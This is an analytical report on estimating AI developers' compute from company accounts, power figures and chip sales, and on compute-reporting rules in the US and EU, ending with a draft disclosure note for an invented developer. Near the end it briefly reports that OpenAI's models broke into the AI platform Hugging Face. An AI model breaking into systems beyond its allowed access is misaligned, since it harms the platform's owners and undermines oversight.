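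Epoch AI also made a rough calculation in the other direction, from capital expenditure to the share spent on Nvidia products. This put Microsoft at about 18 per cent of Nvidia's data centre revenue and Meta at about 11 per cent. Both figures are about 15 per cent below the shares Epoch finally used, so spending alone gives a reasonable estimate for these two companies. The method works for them because both rely mainly on Nvidia for AI chips.

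Google's and Amazon's spending is harder to convert into chips. Amazon has the highest capital expenditure of the group, but a large minority goes on warehouses and other retail infrastructure, and it also buys its own Trainium chips. Google spent roughly $90 billion in 2025, about $18 billion more than Meta, but the data centres it builds for TPUs probably account for more than that difference. Epoch AI concludes that Google's spending is consistent with Google buying less from Nvidia than Meta does, but doesn't show how much less.

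Epoch AI gets its error ranges by running each calculation thousands of times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, then reporting the limits that contain 90 per cent of the results. The table's figures for Google, Meta and CoreWeave count chips they own, and the others count chips they can use.

| End of 2025 | Middle estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Range relative to the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
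| Google | 4.98m | 4.25m–5.85m | −15% to +17% |
| Meta | 2.31m | 1.87m–2.84m | −19% to +23% |
| OpenAI | 1.74m | 1.25m–2.19m | −28% to +26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19m | 0.84m–1.72m | −29% to +45% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85m | 0.81m–0.87m | −5% to +2% |
| SpaceX's AI business | 0.64m | 0.59m–0.79m | −8% to +24% |

CoreWeave's range is probably too narrow. It allows for errors in Nvidia's sales, installation times and watts per chip, but assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as everyone else. The ranges are also not fully independent. Epoch AI's *FAQ* points out that two companies' ranges for Nvidia chips can overlap even when one company almost certainly has more. Much of the uncertainty is about how many chips Nvidia sold in total, and an error there moves both estimates in the same direction.

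### Checks from outside the accounts

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Chips on the books that aren't running; an implausible price per chip | Chip type, and often whether the figure includes cooling |
| Satellite images | Unfinished buildings and cooling; a cluster that started later than the company implied | Which chips are inside and who rents them |
| Chip makers' revenue | Estimates for all owners that add up to more chips than exist | Which buyer got them, and any resale or smuggling |
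| Cloud revenue | A fleet too small or too idle for its sales | Chips the owner uses itself |

Two estimates of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 agree closely. Epoch AI derives 1.74 million H100e from the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI disclosed, while dividing OpenAI's reported cloud spending by rental prices gives 1.64 million. A year earlier, the two methods gave 384,000 and 506,000, a gap of about a third, partly because rounding matters more when the disclosed figure is only 0.6 gigawatts. The larger risk is that OpenAI's gigawatt figures may include cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI gives this a 10 per cent chance, in which case the IT power would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7.

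For Anthropic, the checks disagree. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42 per cent as much as OpenAI, but an OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. OpenAI may have been a biased judge of a rival, and Anthropic's capacity may have arrived late in the year. Anthropic also uses many Google and Amazon chips, which are cheaper to rent. Scaling OpenAI's capacity by spending would give Anthropic about 730,000 H100e instead of 1.19 million.

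Amazon's data centres support the higher figure. Epoch AI estimates that one campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. A second campus in Mississippi, with about 200,000 H100e, was probably for Anthropic too. Neither figure includes the Nvidia chips and TPUs that Anthropic rents elsewhere.

Estimates for all owners of Nvidia chips can't add up to more than Nvidia has sold, which Epoch AI estimates was more than 13 million H100e by the end of 2025. Sales figures don't show where the chips ended up, though. Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e to mainland China in 2024 and 2025, mostly through server assemblers and smaller cloud companies in Asia, and Nvidia would have recorded those as ordinary sales.

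Cloud revenue is a good test of a fleet estimate for a company that rents out all the chips it owns. Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave rented H100s for $2 an hour and Blackwells for $3, with 80 per cent of them in use. Epoch AI's fleet estimate then implies $4.93 billion of revenue for 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. The match is reassuring, but a smaller fleet with 90 per cent in use would produce the same revenue.

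### How close the accounts get

The same conversion can be run on Meta and Alphabet, using the cost of the servers and network equipment each added in 2025. That cost is $33.9 billion for Meta, if all the equipment it retired was servers and network equipment, and $37 billion for Alphabet after deducting retirements. The comparison figures are the growth in Epoch AI's middle estimates over the year.

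| Company and starting figure | H100e from the accounts | Outside estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, all recorded cost | 1,030,000 | 852,000 owned | +21% |
| CoreWeave, cost in service | 695,000 | 781,000 running | −11% |
| SpaceX, servers and networking | 716,000 | 554,000 to 832,000 | +29% to −14% |
| Meta, added in 2025 | 1,220,000 | 1,480,000 | −17% |
| Alphabet, added in 2025 | 1,340,000 | 3,620,000 | −63% |

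Meta's result matches the outside estimate more closely than the method justifies. The calculation assumes that Meta buys ordinary servers in the same small proportion as an AI campus does. If only half of the $33.9 billion went on AI servers and their networking, the result would fall to about 730,000 H100e, half the outside estimate. Any chips that Meta had bought but not installed would make the result too low, because the servers line excludes them. The comparison also isn't fully independent, since Epoch AI used Meta's capital expenditure to set the company's share.

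The error for Alphabet is simpler to explain, because the conversion uses Nvidia's prices for every chip, but most of what Google added was its own cheaper TPUs.

Published accounts can be used to estimate capacity to within about 30 per cent for a company that buys mostly from Nvidia, uses its equipment mainly for AI and reports servers separately. For a company that designs its own chips, the estimate can be wrong by a factor of two or three. If the assumed price per chip is wrong in the same way every year, the error would affect estimates of growth less than estimates of total capacity, so accounts are better for following one company over time than for comparing two.

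Setting the price per GPU from a single physical count removes much of the remaining error. CoreWeave's disclosure of 250,000 GPUs for 2024 implies that it paid closer to $30,000 than $40,000 for each H100 with its server and network. Using $30,000 in the calculation from cost in service raises the estimate for the end of 2025 from 695,000 to about 756,000 H100e, only 3 per cent below the estimate from power.

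## Separate frontier AI work from everything else the chips do

Even a perfect count of Google's or Meta's chips wouldn't show how much capacity its AI laboratory has. Google uses the same kinds of chip to choose advertisements, translate text, answer chatbot users and serve cloud customers, some of whom compete with it. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that their laboratories used roughly 15 per cent of the world total, assuming as a first guess that each laboratory had half of its parent's compute.

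### Google DeepMind, step by step

Epoch AI starts with the chips Google owns and removes those not yet running. It then splits the rest between Google Cloud, which sells to outside customers, and the rest of the company, and estimates DeepMind's share of each part:

DeepMind's compute = chips owned × share running × (cloud share × DeepMind's share of cloud + other share × DeepMind's share of the other part)

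| End of 2025 | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips Google owns (H100e) | 4.98m | 4.25m–5.85m |
| Share running | 69% | 55%–88% |
| Chips running (H100e) | 3.42m | 2.62m–4.55m |
| Share used by Google Cloud | 50% | 45%–55% |
| DeepMind's share of the cloud part | 35% | 20%–61% |
| DeepMind's share of the other part | 57% | 40%–81% |
| DeepMind's share of all running chips | 46% | 32%–67% |
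| DeepMind's compute (H100e) | 1.58m | 1.01m–2.55m |

On the middle estimates, DeepMind used about 1.6 million of Google's H100e, and about the same number were not yet running. Cloud customers used about 1.1 million for work unrelated to DeepMind, and Google's other products used about 0.7 million.

DeepMind gets part of the cloud half because Google Cloud sells businesses access to Gemini, DeepMind's models. Epoch AI reasons that this part was probably less than 1 million H100e, because Anthropic and OpenAI sold more to businesses than Google did, and Anthropic's entire capacity for serving customers was probably below that figure. The rest goes to customers, including Anthropic, who rent chips or run other models. A single chip can be hard to assign to one company. Meta uses Gemini, for example, and *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google limited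 that use in June 2026 because demand exceeded capacity. When a Meta employee sends Gemini a question, a Google chip runs DeepMind's model for a rival, and Epoch AI counts that chip as DeepMind's.

The half that Google Cloud doesn't use is harder to divide. The research firm SemiAnalysis put DeepMind's training and research at about 40 per cent of all Google's compute, which would be 80 per cent of that half. Adding the Gemini app and the AI summaries in Google's search results would leave almost nothing for advertising, YouTube or maps. Either SemiAnalysis's figure is too high or Google's half-and-half split measures something different.

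### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta's estimate has fewer steps. It owned 2.31 million H100e, about a fifth of them AMD chips, and Epoch AI assumes that 74 per cent, or 1.72 million, were running. Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI laboratory, used about 52 per cent of those, or 892,000, with a range of 33 to 81 per cent. Adding about 91,000 that Meta rented gives a middle estimate of 996,000 H100e and a range from 606,000 to 1.64 million. (The middle figures don't add up exactly because Epoch AI takes them from thousands of simulated totals.)

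Most of the other chips run recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements each user sees. These models are now large, and Meta trains them on thousands of GPUs. They support an advertising business worth over $200 billion a year, so Meta has good reason to give them a large share of its chips. Industry analysts guessed on a podcast in mid-2025 that recommender systems used 50 to 60 per cent of Meta's GPUs. SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the compute Meta added that year to the laboratory.

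### Which step widens each range

| Developer, end of 2025 | Middle estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Top ÷ bottom | Main source of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74m | 1.25m–2.19m | 1.7 | What its disclosed 1.9 gigawatts cover |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58m | 1.01m–2.55m | 2.5 | How Google divides its chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19m | 0.84m–1.72m | 2.0 | A power figure estimated by OpenAI |
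| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00m | 0.61m–1.64m | 2.7 | How Meta divides its chips |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.64m | 0.59m–0.79m | 1.3 | Whether more of Colossus 2 was running |

Epoch AI's high estimate for Google is 1.4 times its low estimate for chips owned, 1.7 times for chips running, and 2.5 times for DeepMind's chips. The corresponding ratios for Meta are 1.5, 1.7 and 2.7. Estimating how each company splits its chips internally therefore adds the most uncertainty. If Google disclosed that DeepMind's share was exactly 46 per cent, the range for DeepMind would narrow to between 1.2 million and 2.1 million, about as tight as OpenAI's.

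OpenAI rents its compute and has no advertising systems or cloud customers whose use must be subtracted. The range for Anthropic depends much less on which chips it uses. If Amazon's Trainium2 chips are assumed to account for 80 per cent of the power instead of 20 per cent, the middle estimate falls by only 15 per cent.

These ranges are too wide to rank the leaders. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) concludes that OpenAI may have had a narrow lead over DeepMind, although Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI used. It puts SpaceXAI slightly lower, at 615,000 H100e.

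### What the accounts add to the split

Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, gave the most direct figure on the *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* in February 2026, when she said she expected "just over half of our ML compute" to go to the cloud business in 2026. An earlier statement gave the 2025 share as around half. Both were forecasts, and neither specified whether the share was of money, power or computing speed.

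That ambiguity has little effect on the estimate of DeepMind's share. Suppose she meant half of the money, that all Google's Nvidia chips went to cloud customers, and that they cost twice as much per H100e as Google's own TPUs. Google Cloud would then have only 38 per cent of the H100e, but DeepMind's share of the running fleet would rise only from 46 to 49 per cent, because DeepMind uses a large part of both halves. For the same reason, an outsider who knew Google Cloud's share exactly still couldn't tell whether DeepMind had a third or two-thirds of the fleet.

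*Segment figures* add less. Google Cloud had revenue of $17.7 billion in the last quarter of 2025. At $2 an hour for each H100e, the 1.7 million H100e in the cloud half would bring in about $7.5 billion a quarter if customers rented all of them. A cloud fleet twice as large would also fit within the reported revenue, which includes sales of office software, security and data analysis.

*Shared AI research*, which Alphabet reports in its residual category of Alphabet-level activities, gives a better indication of DeepMind's share. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI research in this category was running at $15 billion to $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, and that an H100e costs Google less than $1 an hour, or about $8,700 a year. If half the research money paid for compute, DeepMind would have had roughly 0.9 million to 1.15 million H100e for research alone. At 30 per cent, it would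 have had 0.5 million to 0.7 million.

The accounts don't give that percentage. The 2025 total of $16.8 billion is nearly 90 per cent of OpenAI's $19 billion research budget for that year, but part of the $16.8 billion went on philanthropy and on corporate finance, personnel and legal costs. The total may also exclude some computing costs, because work tied closely to a product can be reported in that product's segment.

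Meta said early in 2025 that more than half of that year's capital spending would go to its "core business", which includes recommender systems and everything unrelated to AI. If the core business received 51 per cent, up to 49 per cent was left for generative AI. Generative AI's share of AI spending would then be at most 49 per cent if all capital spending went to AI, but could be as much as 82 per cent if only 60 per cent did. The statement therefore puts no useful limit on the laboratory's share.

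CoreWeave's accounts were more informative about Meta's rented compute. Meta had signed cloud deals worth $7 billion to $8 billion a year when fully running, including one with CoreWeave for about $2.3 billion a year. CoreWeave had $2 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and only two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, each accounted for more than 10 per cent of it. Meta therefore paid CoreWeave at most $200 million that quarter, about a third of the full rate, months after signing.

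Executives' comments can also indicate which uses of compute get priority without giving amounts. In October 2026 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that DeepMind's research had first claim on the company's compute, even if that meant fewer cloud sales. EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) notes that he didn't say how much capacity research received.

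### Chips that are waiting, idle or rented out

The delay that Epoch AI assumes between a chip's sale and its first use, half a quarter to two quarters, matters more the faster a fleet grows:

share running = 1 ÷ (yearly growth factor)^(delay in years)

Google's fleet grew about 3.7-fold in 2025 and Meta's about 2.8-fold.

| Delay | Google's share running | Meta's share running |
|---|---|---|
| Half a quarter | 85% | 88% |
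| One quarter | 72% | 77% |
| Two quarters | 52% | 60% |

For Google, assuming the longest delay instead of the shortest changes the estimate by about 1.6 million H100e, as much as the whole estimate for DeepMind. In early 2025, overheating racks delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 by months after cloud companies had received the servers. Delays have probably shortened since then. In March 2026, Ashkenazi told an investor conference that Google tries to match chip deliveries to finished data centres so that chips don't sit in warehouses for months (transcript in Alphabet, 2026).

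Assuming the same installation delay for every chip can also mislead. Suppose a fleet triples in a year to 100,000 chips, and owners install a third of all chips immediately and the rest after a year. About 56,000 chips would be running, but assuming a one-year delay for every chip would give 33,000.

Accounts can help when a company reports servers in service, as Meta does, because that figure excludes uninstalled servers. An estimate based on it avoids the adjustment for the delay between sale and installation that an estimate based on chip makers' sales needs.

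Operational chips may still be idle. Epoch AI counts the capacity a developer has available but doesn't model how much of it is in use. Property accounts don't show this either, since straight-line depreciation is the same for a busy chip and an idle one. At Google, the gap between available and used capacity was probably small in 2026, because Pichai expected demand to exceed supply all year.

Owners can also rent capacity out faster than they can build it. In mid-2026 SpaceX's two Colossus campuses had about 1.4 million H100e. Anthropic's deal covered at least 280,000 of these. Google was due to rent 110,000 GPUs from October, probably another 280,000 H100e, for $920 million a month. Together the deals would take at least 40 per cent of the mid-year fleet away from SpaceXAI's own researchers. If these are service contracts, they would not change the property figure that either SpaceX or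 Google reports.

### Training and serving on the same machines

Developers can train a model and answer customers' questions on the same chips. Training now includes long stretches in which a model generates answers for grading, which is much like serving customers. Google's internal work runs mostly on TPUs, and Ashkenazi stressed the value of "moving that capacity to where it's needed". A record of the hardware therefore can't show what the chips are doing on a given day.

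For a developer that rents its compute, the income statement is more useful than the balance sheet, because it separates research from the cost of serving customers. Reported spending figures suggest that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, which puts about 900,000 H100e in research. One training run would use far less than that. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of released models.

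### One training run depends on one site

In a large training run, each chip works on part of the problem and exchanges results with the others after every step, often within seconds. Slow links leave chips idle, so developers prefer to put all the chips for a run on a single fast network. Joining several sites with fibre is possible but harder. The largest possible run therefore depends on how many chips a company has linked together, as well as how many it owns.

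Meta had about 829,000 H100e at the end of 2024, including one cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models. The largest run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released, used 32,000 H100s. Meta's fleet had 26 times that capacity.

| Fleet | Total (H100e) | Site or cluster (H100e) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, end of 2024 | 1.36m owned | 80,000 at Papillion, Nebraska, in August 2024 | 6% |
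| xAI, end of 2024 | 203,000 used | 167,000 at Colossus 1 | 82% |
| Meta, end of 2024 | 829,000 owned | 100,000 in one cluster | 12% |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | 1.19m used | 470,000 at New Carlisle, Indiana | 39% |
| SpaceXAI, end of 2025 | 635,000 used | 278,000 at Colossus 2 | 44% |

At the end of 2024, Google owned nearly seven times as much compute as xAI used, but xAI had the larger site. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Colossus 1 overtook Google's Papillion as the largest known AI data centre within a month of Papillion taking the record. The record has since doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. The world's total AI compute grew at a similar rate in 2025, threefold, so totals may be a fair guide to how fast the largest sites grow but a poor guide to who has them.

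A company-wide figure can hide how concentrated a company's chips are. CoreWeave had about 781,000 H100e running in 43 data centres at the end of 2025, an average of 18,000 each, though some are surely much larger and several may share a campus. SpaceX had between 554,000 and 832,000 H100e, nearly all of it at two campuses near Memphis. Their property notes would suggest similar fleets, but SpaceX could put more than 250,000 H100e on one site. Epoch AI's *Data on GPU clusters* (2025) records the location, hardware, estimated cost and power draw of individual clusters, which an outsider would need to see this difference.

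## Compare the accounts with direct reports of compute

Accounts give a total in dollars for a whole company, while a regulator mostly needs to know how many chips are at one site and who is using them. A government can require companies to report that. The United States came close to doing so in 2024, and the European Union now requires developers to report part of it. But no American or EU law in force appears to require a developer to report all the compute it can use.

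### The American reports that stopped

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, security and test results. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. Commerce began with a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent quarterly system that September (Federal Register, 2024).

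Anyone in the United States would have had to email Commerce by the 15th of January, April, July and October about any training run of more than 10^26 operations, any newly acquired cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, and any plans for either in the next six months. Commerce would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year.

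OpenAI, though private, would have had to report exactly as Alphabet did. The reports would also have been faster than accounts. When Anthropic took over SpaceX's Colossus 1 cluster in May 2026, Commerce would have heard by 15 July, or by 15 April if Anthropic had already planned a large enough training run there. (The proposal doesn't define possession, so renting a cluster might not have counted by itself.)

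However, many chips would have gone unreported because the hardware threshold applied to each cluster separately. CoreWeave's data centres average about 18,000 H100e each, well below the threshold of roughly 50,000, so it would probably have reported few of them. The proposal also did not specify the precision of the operations. An H100 is half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, so a company could have argued that the threshold was 100,000 H100s.

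President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. The policy database AGORA lists the Commerce proposal as never finalised, though Commerce doesn't appear to have formally withdrawn it. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up voluntary government reviews of frontier models before release. O'Brien (2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner's complaint that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". PPC Land lists the June order's other main parts as a cybersecurity clearinghouse, defences for federal agencies, and hiring, none of which involves reports on clusters.

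### The EU counts operations

The EU's AI Act applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it, and report the estimated compute and the method they used, according to PPC Land. The Commission reasons that companies can foresee reaching the threshold because they allocate chips well before a large run. Developers must also document the operations used, the training time and the model's energy consumption, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Keeping a model in-house doesn't necessarily exempt it, according to Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

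*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's research centre, describes two ways to estimate the operations. One starts from the hardware:

operations = chips × peak speed of each chip × seconds of training × share of peak speed achieved

The second method estimates training operations from the model itself. For a standard language model, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) it trained on. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would take about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. This method is harder to apply to models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

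Neither method shows a monitor how large a fleet is. Suppose 20,000 H100s train a model for 90 days at 35 per cent of their 16-bit peak speed. They would perform about 5.4 × 10^25 operations and cross the EU threshold after 17 days. But 60,000 H100s would perform the same number of operations in 30 days. The EU's unit measures compute used on one model, while both the accounts and the 2024 American proposal measure equipment.

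Developers can also disagree about which operations count toward a model's total. Casper and colleagues would include abandoned training branches and the training of any "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learned from. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million, a figure that left out its teacher model. They criticise guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for letting developers leave out discarded branches. But they would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, so that counting it doesn't discourage developers from doing it.

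The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

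Such a small unit would struggle to find undeclared training runs. A developer with 500,000 H100s could perform about 1.4 × 10^27 operations in a quarter at 35 per cent of peak performance, and the 90-day run above would use only 4 per cent of that. The rest could go to customers' queries, experiments or a second large run that the developer never declared.

### Electricity reports and state laws

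The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive also requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report on power, energy and water use by 15 May each year. That is enough power for only about 340 H100s, so the directive covers far smaller sites than the American proposal did. The Commission publishes totals for countries and for the EU but keeps the figures for each site confidential. A regulator with access to those figures would know a site's megawatts but not its chip types, which can change its capacity nearly twofold. Most of the largest known training sites are in the United States, where the directive does not apply.

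California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, and tell a state office about serious incidents, but they do not have to report how much compute they have or how much they used. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and is due to apply from January 2027. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have done more for monitoring by requiring operators of large clusters to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a powerful model, but California's governor vetoed it in September 2024.

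| Law or proposal | Who reports | Unit | How often | Recipient, and what is public | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal, 2024 (never in force) | Anyone in the US above either threshold | Operations per training run, operations per second per cluster | Quarterly | Commerce Department; nothing public | Commerce, through follow-up questions |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10^25 operations | Operations, training time and energy per model | Once per model, then on request | European Commission; compute figures confidential | AI Office |
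| EU energy reporting | Data centres of 500 kilowatts or more | Megawatts and energy used | Yearly | EU database; only totals public | No routine outside audit |
| California and New York | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | No compute figure | Per model and per incident | State offices; safety documents public | No routine outside audit |

### Sources that need no report from the developer

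Some of the best evidence comes from companies and agencies that deal with the developer. Chip makers publish their sales every quarter but seldom name their customers. Export licences are more precise, because an exporter has to tell the US government the type and number of chips, the buyer and the intended use before shipping them. However, the government keeps applications confidential, and chips that stay in the United States need no licence. A draft rule would have extended licensing to AI chip exports anywhere in the world, creating an official record of nearly all American AI chips going abroad. *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March 2026.

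A large data centre needs a grid connection, and often generator permits, long before any chips arrive. Utilities and local authorities publish some of these documents, which give the power capacity in megawatts and the location, often under the name of a project company. Satellite images later show when the halls and cooling equipment are finished, though estimates of chip counts still have the errors described earlier. Epoch AI's dataset of clusters is free to download.

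### All of them against the five tests

| Source | Coverage | Completeness | Conversion to H100e | Attribution | Timeliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited accounts | Listed companies, and private ones in Britain | Owned chips; leased ones unevenly | Within about 30% for Nvidia buyers, two- or threefold error for Google | Owner, seldom the user | 1 to 4 months for total property |
| US proposal, 2024 | Anyone in the US | Large clusters only | Almost direct | Holder of the cluster, developer of the run | 15 days after the quarter, and plans six months ahead |
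| EU AI Act | Developers within EU law | Runs above the threshold; no fleet | Not possible from operations alone | A named model | Two weeks, sometimes before the run |
| EU energy reporting | Sites in the EU | Nearly all sizes of site | Nearly twofold range | Operator, not tenant | Yearly |
| California and New York | Frontier developers | No compute figure | None | Developer | At release |
| Chip makers' sales | All their buyers | New chips sold; not Google's own | Good for Nvidia | Buyers mostly unnamed | 1 to 4 months |
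| Export licences | Restricted destinations | No domestic chips | Direct | Named buyer; resale can hide the user | Before shipment |
| Power connections | Any large site | No chip types | Nearly twofold range | Often a project company | Often years ahead |
| Satellite images | Large, visible sites | Buildings and cooling | Rough | No tenant | Days to months |

The accounts are weakest for converting book value into compute and attributing that compute to a developer, which is where direct reports are most useful. They also omit private American companies such as OpenAI. A government that wanted only a good estimate of each developer's compute would do better with something like the 2024 proposal, if the threshold applied to a company's whole fleet instead of to each cluster.

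The accounts offer more reason to trust the reported figure than direct reports do, a matter the five tests don't cover. An independent auditor checks the annual accounts, partly by tracing samples of equipment to invoices and to the machines themselves. The chief executive and finance chief must certify the accounts, and wilfully certifying false ones can bring up to 20 years in prison. The Defense Production Act, the legal basis for the 2024 proposal, sets a maximum penalty of one year in prison and a $10,000 fine for wilfully refusing to report. The Act lets the government inspect books and premises, but the proposal included no programme of inspections.

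Audits have limits too. Auditors might give a clean opinion despite an error too small to count as material, which at Alphabet's size could still be several billion dollars. They review quarterly figures only lightly. The megawatts that CoreWeave and SpaceX publish are the most useful physical figures, but they have the least assurance because they appear outside the audited financial statements.

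A regulator could still use audited accounts to catch a false report of chips. On the assumptions used earlier, Alphabet added about $31 billion of AI servers and their networking in 2025. If Alphabet reported adding 3.6 million H100e, Epoch AI's estimate, the implied cost would be about $8,600 per H100e, which is plausible for a company that designs its own chips. If it reported only 1 million, the implied cost would be $31,000, compared with the roughly $20,000 per H100e that a buyer of Nvidia's Blackwells pays. Alphabet might answer that much of the money went on ordinary servers, but the regulator could then ask to see the invoices.

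### The White House accord leaves compute out

In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies promised outside audits of their safety controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that oversees all of this. None of these layers requires a count of chips or operations.

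An auditor could still come across compute records. To confirm that a developer monitors every training run, the auditor would need a complete list of runs, and the obvious way to check that list would be to compare it with the cluster logs. But the accord doesn't require this, and it doesn't restrict the choice of auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment or what independence means. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and so has a commercial interest in the objection, but a developer could satisfy the accord with a very narrow audit.

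The companies have until 31 December to hire their auditors and until 31 January to adopt minimum standards for their controls. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which own much of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, did not sign. So even if the accord had covered compute, it would have missed many of the owners.

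### Who should see the reports

The Commerce Department called the information it wanted to collect "extremely sensitive". A full report would show where and when a developer plans to train its next model and how it protects the model. Spies and saboteurs could use all of this, and competitors could use the training plans to judge when a rival will release a new model and how large it will be. Companies also have more reason to answer candidly if their answers stay private. The Defense Production Act therefore forbids the government to publish these answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence.

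But secrecy also meant that outsiders had no figures to consult once the reports stopped. Commerce doesn't appear to have published any from its January 2024 survey, so outsiders can't use them to see how fast the clusters have grown. The accounts for the same year are still on the SEC's website. Publication also lets more people check the numbers, which matters when the official unit has 36 staff. Even regulators can end up relying on what companies choose to publish. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

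There is a strong case for keeping plans, security measures and the location of particular runs secret, but a much weaker one for withholding a company's total compute from a few months earlier. OpenAI, CoreWeave and SpaceX have all disclosed their capacity in gigawatts or megawatts, and Epoch AI publishes estimates for the rest. The hardest case is how Google and Meta divide their compute internally. Outside estimates of Google DeepMind's compute are so wide that rivals would learn something from an exact figure, but that is also the figure a public monitor most lacks.

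## Write a disclosure rule and foresee how companies would respond

Companies already hold the records behind a figure for total compute. Accountants log the chips they capitalise, and cloud suppliers bill by the chip-hour. How much outsiders learned would depend on which of those records a rule covered:

- *Net book value.* Each company reports AI hardware as a class of its own in the property note.
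- *Cost by year.* Each company also gives the recorded cost of its AI hardware, split by the year the chips entered service. The Gillis petition to the SEC asks for roughly this.
- *Physical quantities.* Each company states how many chips of each model it has, or how much IT power they draw.
- *Full note.* Each company gives all of this, adds the capacity it rents and subtracts the capacity it rents out.

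### The full note, filled in

It helps to draft the full note first, because the shorter versions are the same note with lines removed. This draft would apply to any company that publishes accounts and can use more than 10,000 H100e. That much capacity costs about $200 million to buy new as Blackwell chips.

1. For each model of chip, state the number, the year it entered service, the recorded cost and the net book value. Include fully depreciated chips that still run.
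2. Show separately any chips that suppliers have delivered but the company has not switched on.
3. Add the chips the company can use under a lease, a cloud contract or any other arrangement, whoever owns them. Give the earliest date on which either side can end the arrangement.
4. Subtract chips rented to others. Name any supplier or customer that accounts for more than a tenth of the total.
5. Convert the total into H100e and IT power, and state the conversion rates.
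6. State the largest number of chips on one training network, and how the quarter's chip-hours divided between research and training, serving customers, other work and idle time.

Line 5 needs a definition of IT power, since CoreWeave publishes "active power" and SpaceX a "nameplate compute draw", and neither term makes clear whether cooling is included. A rule-writer could start from the glossary of GRESB, which runs a sustainability benchmark for property. It defines a data centre's capacity in megawatts as the maximum load of network, server and storage equipment that the site can support.

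Suppose an invented developer, Larkfield, fills in the note for 31 December 2026.

| Capacity | Chip | Number | In use since | Recorded cost ($bn) | Net book value ($bn) | H100e (thousand) | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned | Nvidia H100 | 40,000 | Jan 2024 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 40.0 | 59 |
| Owned | Nvidia GB300 | 60,000 | Jan 2026 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 151.8 | 135 |
| Leased for five years from a financing vehicle | Google TPUv7 | 100,000 | July 2026 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 230.0 | 170 |
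| Cloud contract, 90 days' notice | Nvidia GB200 | 150,000 | May 2026 | None | None | 379.5 | 312 |
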